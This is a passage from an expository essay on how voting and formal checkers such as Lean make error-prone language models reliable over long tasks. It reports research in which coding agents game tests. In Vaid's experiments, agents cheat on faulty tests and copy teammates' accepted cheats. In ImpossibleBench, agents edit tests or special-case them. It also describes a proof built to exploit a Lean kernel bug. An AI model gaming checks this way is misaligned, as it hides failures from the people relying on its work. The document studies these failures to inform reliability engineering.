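Engineers, then, can make a machine reliable by adding parts only if the parts' error rate is below a threshold. The threshold and the number of parts needed depend on the design. The machine must also keep restoring stored information because it decays, as Gács (1986) later pointed out. Still, von Neumann's machine is a counterexample to the idea that an error rate nobody can remove must ruin a long computation.

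### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

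MAKER, the system built by Meyerson and colleagues, uses a separate model call for each move. Each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Because the prompt never includes a long record of earlier answers, the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed can't develop.

MAKER repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are malformed or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that the reasoning behind them has probably gone wrong.

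The chance that a vote picks the right move has a simple formula. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, such as one with a right votes and b wrong ones, where a − b = k. Its probability is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability pᵇ(1 − p)ᵃ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. That ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins:

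P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of finishing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. The table gives the results for a model that gets 99% of moves right.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of solving the whole puzzle | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
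| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the number of calls by a third and the chance of success from about a third to about 99%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a billion-step task would need a lead of six for a 99.9% chance of success. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong could solve the 20-disk puzzle with k = 9, using about 11 votes per move.

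The small steps are essential. If each call made 1,000 moves, two answers would rarely agree on all of them, and a 99% accurate model would cost about 23,000 times more to run, by Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, for the full run. Its error rate was about one move in a thousand, and they calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. They estimated that using it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. An open model appeared cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable, a problem for a job that takes more than three million calls. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. By LeCun's formula, the same model would have had practically no chance of doing so without voting.

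Any programmer could solve the puzzle with a few lines of code, and Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy. They acknowledge both points and say they were testing whether models can carry out a long plan, separately from whether they can devise one. In a smaller experiment, agents also voted on how to split up a multiplication problem. With enough votes, they correctly multiplied all the pairs of five-digit numbers they were given and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

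### What shared errors do to a vote

All these calculations assume that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that each component in the first example still fails 10% of the time, but a tenth of those failures hit all the components at once.

| Components | Failure rate with independent errors | Failure rate if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
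| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| Very many | practically 0 | 1% |

Shared errors hardly matter with three components, but they soon account for most of the failures as more components are added. No number of components can bring the failure rate below 1%.

Long tasks are much more sensitive to repeated errors. Suppose a model gets 99% of Hanoi moves right, but a tenth of its errors come from moves that it gets wrong in the same way every time. The puzzle would contain about 1,050 such moves, and voting would give the wrong answer on all of them, whatever the value of k. For even a 50% chance of finishing, such moves could make up no more than about one in 1.5 million moves, or one in 15,000 of the model's errors.

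MAKER succeeded, so the puzzle can't have contained any moves of this kind for gpt-4.1-mini. The preliminary evidence for that was weak. Meyerson and colleagues had run the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But at an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a one in ten chance of recurring in the other run, there would be about a one in three chance that none did.

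The full run contained some shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and repaired malformed ones. Discarding such answers reduced it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

One move needed 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, sometimes writing it at one end of the list and sometimes at the other. MAKER compared positions as well as moves, so these votes were split between two wrong answers, and the right answer eventually won.

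### Programs written separately

When several components fail together because they share a flaw, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Copies of a program are an extreme case, since they all contain the same bugs. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and putting their outputs to a vote, a method called N-version programming. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs' outputs differed.

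The classic test of whether such programs fail independently is a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

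Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two tests.

Voting would still have helped. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while at least two programs in an average group of three would have failed together about 37 times. That is a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, as the multiplication rule assumes, at least two programs would have failed together about once, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

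About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Using programmers from two universities didn't protect against shared faults, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They caution that the experiment used one fairly small program, and say N-version programming may still be worthwhile if engineers allow for shared failures.

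N-version programming used to be rare because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write. How much it helps will depend on how often those models make the same mistakes.

### Language models that fail together

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, whereas random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Some wrong options are tempting, and people might also converge on them. But the more accurate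 models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not be better at correcting each other's errors by voting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k voters have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The panel had nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2, and by this formula a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6. For human annotators, the corresponding figure was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have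 been unanimously wrong. The right answers came from a majority of 100 people, though, and some of the questions were ambiguous, so part of the "error" is disagreement with popular opinion.

The first three rows of the next table come from Kohli's panel. The last comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

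| Task | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two sentences are related, first collection | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| How two sentences are related, second collection | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In three of the four rows, a user would have done better asking only the best model, partly because the weaker models outvoted it. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate models, but the standard methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

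Voting among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared error.

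Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to establish this limit. In Chen's data, they predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only about 2% of problems. Suppose, for example, that three components each fail half the time and no two have correlated failures. All three fail together a quarter of the time if the number of failures is always odd, but never if it is always even. A company that chooses its models by pairwise correlation could therefore badly underestimate how often they will all fail at once.

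Using models from different developers may also help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false statements, both will wrongly accept the same statement in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 4.2% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, which would lower the shared errors in this example from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while ρ stayed at 0.36 would lower the shared errors to 2.0%. In the actual test, which inferred each model's verdict from its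 internal activity, shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, they rose slightly.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

MAKER used one model throughout, so it relied on the model's errors varying from one attempt to the next. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks in one group, which suggests that errors often don't vary in this way. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found the same problem with single moves.

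They used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces along a row by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained the winning strategy. In the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never exceeded 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

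The voting formula shows why those few moves are fatal. If the model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, a vote with k = 3 picks the right move 23% of the time, and a vote with k = 10 does so less than 2% of the time. As with von Neumann's gates, more voting lowers accuracy when the error rate is above the threshold.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if every answer agrees. If the answers differ, LEAD has the model play eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before, and then takes a vote on the disputed move. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. The table compares LEAD with plain voting at k = 3.

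| Model | n | Moves | Puzzles solved with plain voting | Puzzles solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With plain voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one. A constant risk of error at every step could not produce that pattern, but a few hard moves that appear only in some puzzle sizes could. This fits Wan and colleagues' explanation of why models fail on long chains of API calls.

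LEAD didn't always beat plain voting. A Qwen model solved all the puzzles of size 14 with plain voting but 84% with LEAD. LEAD also looks ahead only when the answers disagree. If a model made the same wrong move 99% of the time, 13 answers would all agree on it 88% of the time, and LEAD would accept it without looking ahead.

Different models had trouble with largely different moves, which is more encouraging than the results on multiple-choice questions. A mixed group of models might get moves right that a single model would get wrong. Chen also found that a varied group of models of similar quality did better than repeated answers from a single model.

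### Agents that copy one another

Voters can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade code written just to get past the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault.

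When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose three such agents vote on whether to submit a cheat. If they work separately and each cheats 7% of the time, a majority cheats 1.4% of the time. If the other two first see the first agent's accepted work, and respond at the rates Vaid measured, a majority cheats about 7% of the time, so the team is no safer than a single agent.

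In one experiment, 34% of the agents that saw earlier cheats in the record still cheated, even though an AI reviewer had rejected 171 of the 172 cheats. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to get past the test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. When agents could see one cheater and the system had not labelled the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 cheated if they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after a second warning. But once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

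The results don't apply to every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no program could pass without cheating. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

MAKER avoids the danger because its voters never see each other's answers. Many real teams of agents can't work that way, since one agent has to build on code or notes that another wrote. These agents could still vote on particular decisions before seeing what the others chose.

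### Which tasks can be divided

Voting can make a system reliable over a million steps only if the task has some unusual properties. Someone must be able to divide it into small steps, each of which a model can do from a short description. Correct answers to a step must be easy to recognize as the same, so that their votes can be counted together. The right answer must also be the most common one at every step.

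Much clerical work, such as copying figures from forms, matching invoices to orders and calculating payslips, consists mostly of short steps with one right answer each. Voting is especially useful when a step can't be undone, because the vote takes place before the action. A payroll system, for example, could require several matching calculations before it sends each payment.

Programming is an intermediate case. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a vote on the text would fail, but software can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, as Knight and Leveson did. Essays, product designs and legal strategies can't be run and compared in this way. Ten good answers may all differ, and a vote among them would either produce no winner or favour the most conventional one.

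Other tasks are hard to divide because nobody knows the steps in advance. Someone looking for the cause of a fault chooses each test based on the last result. Meyerson and colleagues call this kind of work insight and leave it largely to future research. They suggest treating each decision about how to divide the task as a step and voting on that too. But if most of the voters overlook the same possibility, they will leave it out of the division, and every later vote will be about the wrong steps. In the insurance call about the burst pipe, for example, taking five votes on every question in the claim form would still miss the caller's mother.

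## Correcting errors with a checker

Voting works only when the right answer is also the most common one. A checker that accepts or rejects each proposed answer can pick out a right answer even if it turns up only once in a hundred attempts. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find the factors of 8,051, but they could quickly check 83 × 97 by multiplying.

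Suppose a generator, such as a language model, gives a right answer with probability p. The checker accepts every right answer, and also a share f of the wrong ones, which is its false-accept rate. Of all attempts, a share p are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. Therefore

P(right, if accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 1%, a million attempts produce 10,000 right answers and 990,000 wrong ones. If f is 1%, the checker accepts the right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. If f is one in a million, the checker accepts about one wrong answer from the same generator, so about one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong for three generators.

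| False-accept rate (f) | p = 50% | p = 1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 90.8% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 49.7% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 50% |

The share of wrong answers that the checker accepts has to be small compared with p, the chance that the generator's answer is right. A checker that is good enough for routine work can therefore be useless on a very hard problem, where p is low. A low p also slows the work, since a generator that is right 1% of the time needs about a hundred attempts for each right answer.

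### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

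Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof applies earlier results to one another. For example, applying the result that the square of any even number is even to the result that 6 is even proves that 36 is even. The step is valid only if the second result is exactly what the first requires, and a small program called the kernel checks this for every step.

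The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. A model can make up a theorem or guess a thousand times and waste only computing time, because the kernel rejects the bad steps and the model can try again. A fallible model can therefore write a very long correct proof. If it averaged one uncorrected error per million lines, a text of 17 million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of being free of errors under LeCun's formula.

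### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A proof of that length appeared on November 20, 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

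Alpöge had guided Claude through repeated attempts over several months, according to the press coverage that Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes. Alpöge published only the Lean code, with no paper for people to read. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, and later called that a joke.)

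Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there, so the statement did not come from Claude.
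2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the first day's checks of the proof. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one of the proof's constructions, but a newer version of one of them accepted the proof.

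The proof is strong evidence against the idea that an error-prone system can't produce a long piece of work without errors. It is weaker evidence about autonomy. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that a real AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process. Because the checker verified the proof, its correctness does not depend on Alpöge's role, but the checker could not identify which ideas were worth trying.

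### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

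*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what had happened. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The disproof filled that part with something the old nanoda would accept. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

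The chance that two checkers both accept a wrong answer is the product of their false-accept rates only if their errors are independent, which they aren't for a proof built to get past both. The false-accept rate depends on both the checker and how the generator produces its answers.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, had caught all of them. The mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof in ordinary use.

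Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche isn't wholly independent of the kernel. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could also make it fail, but a translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against that.

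Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The proof could be wrong only if the same flawed argument got past all of them. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), con-leche's creator reports not having seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to.

### Errors in published proofs

Computer checking has also exposed mistakes by human mathematicians. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Over several decades, about 100 mathematicians proved that the known list of finite simple groups is complete, in a proof that fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

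In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version. Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages of the original proof.

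The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave a different proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The human proof contained real errors but still reached the right conclusion. The AI agents presumably made far more errors, but the kernel kept them out of the finished proof.

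### What a formal check leaves open

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's post on Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean these numbers include zero, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

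Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. A theorem that starts "for every number that is both even and odd" is true whatever comes next, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

The formal statement of the classification of simple groups is harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, using definitions that experts have vetted. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully, and he thought the best evidence that they were right was that the theorem had a proof. A definition that was too narrow would leave a real group off the list and make the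 theorem false, so the proof is good evidence that no definition is too narrow. It is weaker evidence that none is too broad.

Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily have assumed so.

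A written proof can also differ from its formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch means that the Lean check doesn't verify the written reasoning, but the theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose.

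### Proofreading in DNA

Living cells also check the output of a fallible process. When a cell divides, enzymes called polymerases copy its DNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical units, or bases. Each base pairs with only one of the others, so the old strand is a template for the new one. Textbooks give approximate error rates for three successive stages of copying.

| Stage | Share of earlier errors that remain | Error rate afterwards | Errors in copying a human cell's DNA |
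|---|---|---|---|
| The polymerase selects a matching base | – | 1 in 100,000 | 64,000 |
| The polymerase proofreads its last addition | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 640 |
| Other proteins repair mismatches | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.6 |

In the second stage, a wrong base at the end of the new strand fits badly, which slows the polymerase down. This gives another part of the enzyme time to cut the base off before the polymerase adds another in its place. In the third stage, proteins detect bulges where two bases don't match and remove a stretch of the new strand, and a polymerase copies that section again.

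The repair proteins must distinguish the new strand from the original. Otherwise, they would change the original to match the error about half the time. In the bacterium *E. coli*, they identify the new strand by chemical marks that it lacks for a short time after copying. People who inherit a defect in mismatch repair have a much higher risk of bowel cancer, because errors that the repair would have removed stay in their cells.

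Every stage compares the new strand with the original, so none can detect that the original was harmful. A cell therefore copies a disease-causing gene as faithfully as any other. Similarly, a proof checker cannot detect that it was given the wrong theorem.

### Work without a good checker

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most paid work can't be tested so definitely. No program can decide whether a legal strategy is wise, or whether a new test for AI systems is useful, which was one of the tasks METR's models failed.

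A check often covers only part of the job. An accounting program can confirm that a company's books balance, but they will still balance if an agent pays the wrong supplier or leaves out an invoice. Software tests have the same weakness. A program meant to sort lists can pass five tests by storing the five expected answers instead of sorting anything.

A person can check work that a program can't, but may have to repeat much of it. A lawyer who must read every case an agent cites saves little time. If the lawyer reads only the summary, the false-accept rate goes up.

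### Searching against an imperfect checker

Retrying until the checker accepts an answer works well if the generator has a reasonable chance of success on every task. Suppose instead that it is right half the time on half of its tasks and never right on the others, and that f is 1%. With one attempt per task, 97% of accepted answers are right. With up to a hundred attempts, only 61% are. The generator soon solves the tasks it can do, so most of the extra attempts go to the impossible ones, where each wrong answer has a 1% chance of being accepted.

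The same thing happens when a checker gives scores and software picks the answer with the highest one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as the true standard of quality and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then generated n answers to each question and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. The true quality of the chosen answers roughly followed

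quality = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how intensive the search is, and α and β depend on the imitation. Quality rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls, although the score the imitation gives keeps rising. If quality peaked when choosing the best of 10 answers, it would return to its starting level when choosing the best of about 740. With better imitations, quality peaked at a larger d.

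*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents exploit faulty tests. It changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by violating them, so every pass was a false accept. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of software repair tasks, each with a single altered expected value. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized the test cases. More capable models generally cheated more.

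The false-accept rate should be lower than that 76% in ordinary programming, because an agent has less reason to cheat when an honest solution exists. The rate also varies widely between models and set-ups, and few of Vaid's agents cheated when they worked alone. Hiding the tests from the agents made cheating rare in *ImpossibleBench*, but it also takes away feedback an honest agent could use to fix its mistakes.

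### Models checking their own work

If a model could check its own answers reliably, many more tasks would have a cheap checker. But a review can also spoil answers that were right. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

For a model that starts at 95.5% accuracy, a review that corrected half of the errors would add about 2.3 percentage points. Changing more than 2.4% of the right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain.

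Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this on school maths problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to review their answers and revise them if necessary. In a separate test, they used the answer key to stop the models from revising an answer once it was right.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by the answer key |
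|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |

The models could correct some of their mistakes, but they weren't good enough at telling which answers needed correcting. Both models are now old, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering.

A later experiment suggests that part of the problem is habit. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models without that training on the same errors, placed once in a user's message and once in the model's own earlier text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the failures to training examples that rarely show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. A participant in the 2023 discussion of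 LeCun's argument had suggested much the same. Models trained by reinforcement learning get more practice at fixing their own mistakes.

Better habits don't give a model information it lacks, such as the test results that the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study relied on. Having a second model review the work keeps the first from trusting its own text, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewer will often accept the same wrong answer.

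## How much reliability autonomy needs and how it can be shown

Voting and checking can lower a system's failure rate. Before leaving the system unsupervised, a firm also has to decide what failure rate it can accept and find out whether the system meets it. Critics who rely on premise 3 often don't specify an acceptable rate, and if that rate is very low, it may be impossible to find out whether a system meets it.

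### Setting a tolerable failure rate

Engineers set the limit according to the harm a failure would do. In their September 2026 survey of reliability engineering for AI, Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. A firm can work backwards from the same product:

tolerable failure rate = acceptable average loss per job / cost of one failure

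The table assumes that a firm will accept an average loss of 10 cents per job. The costs are also assumptions.

| Job | Cost of one failure | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft that a colleague will read | $1 | 1 in 10 |
| Refunding a customer | $50 | 1 in 500 |
| Paying a supplier | $5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Running a command that could wipe the customer records | $1 million | 1 in 10 million |

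The reliability that autonomy requires depends on the task, because the tolerable error rate varies by a factor of a million within one office. An agent that is wrong once in a thousand jobs could write drafts and refund customers, but it shouldn't pay suppliers by itself.

An average is a poor guide when one failure could ruin a firm. Pan and colleagues say that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Engineers usually limit the chance that a catastrophe will ever happen.

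The best-known limit of this kind is civil aviation's, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. At one failure per billion hours, a given system has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet in those 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, so a looser limit would mean accepting several disasters.

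Littlewood and Strigini also mention an air traffic control computer allowed at most three seconds out of service a year, and an urban train processor limited to one failure in a trillion hours. But they don't think every dangerous job needs such high reliability. Surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating where a human surgeon couldn't. For such jobs, the relevant standard is the failure rate of the people who do them now.

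### Using less reliable parts

A tolerable failure rate applies to the whole system, and the agent inside it can fail much more often. Suppose a firm's agent gets one supplier payment in 200 wrong, which is 250 times the tolerable rate in the table. The firm adds three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Share of remaining errors it misses | Wrong payments that go through |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 200 |
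| The agent refers doubtful payments to a clerk | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
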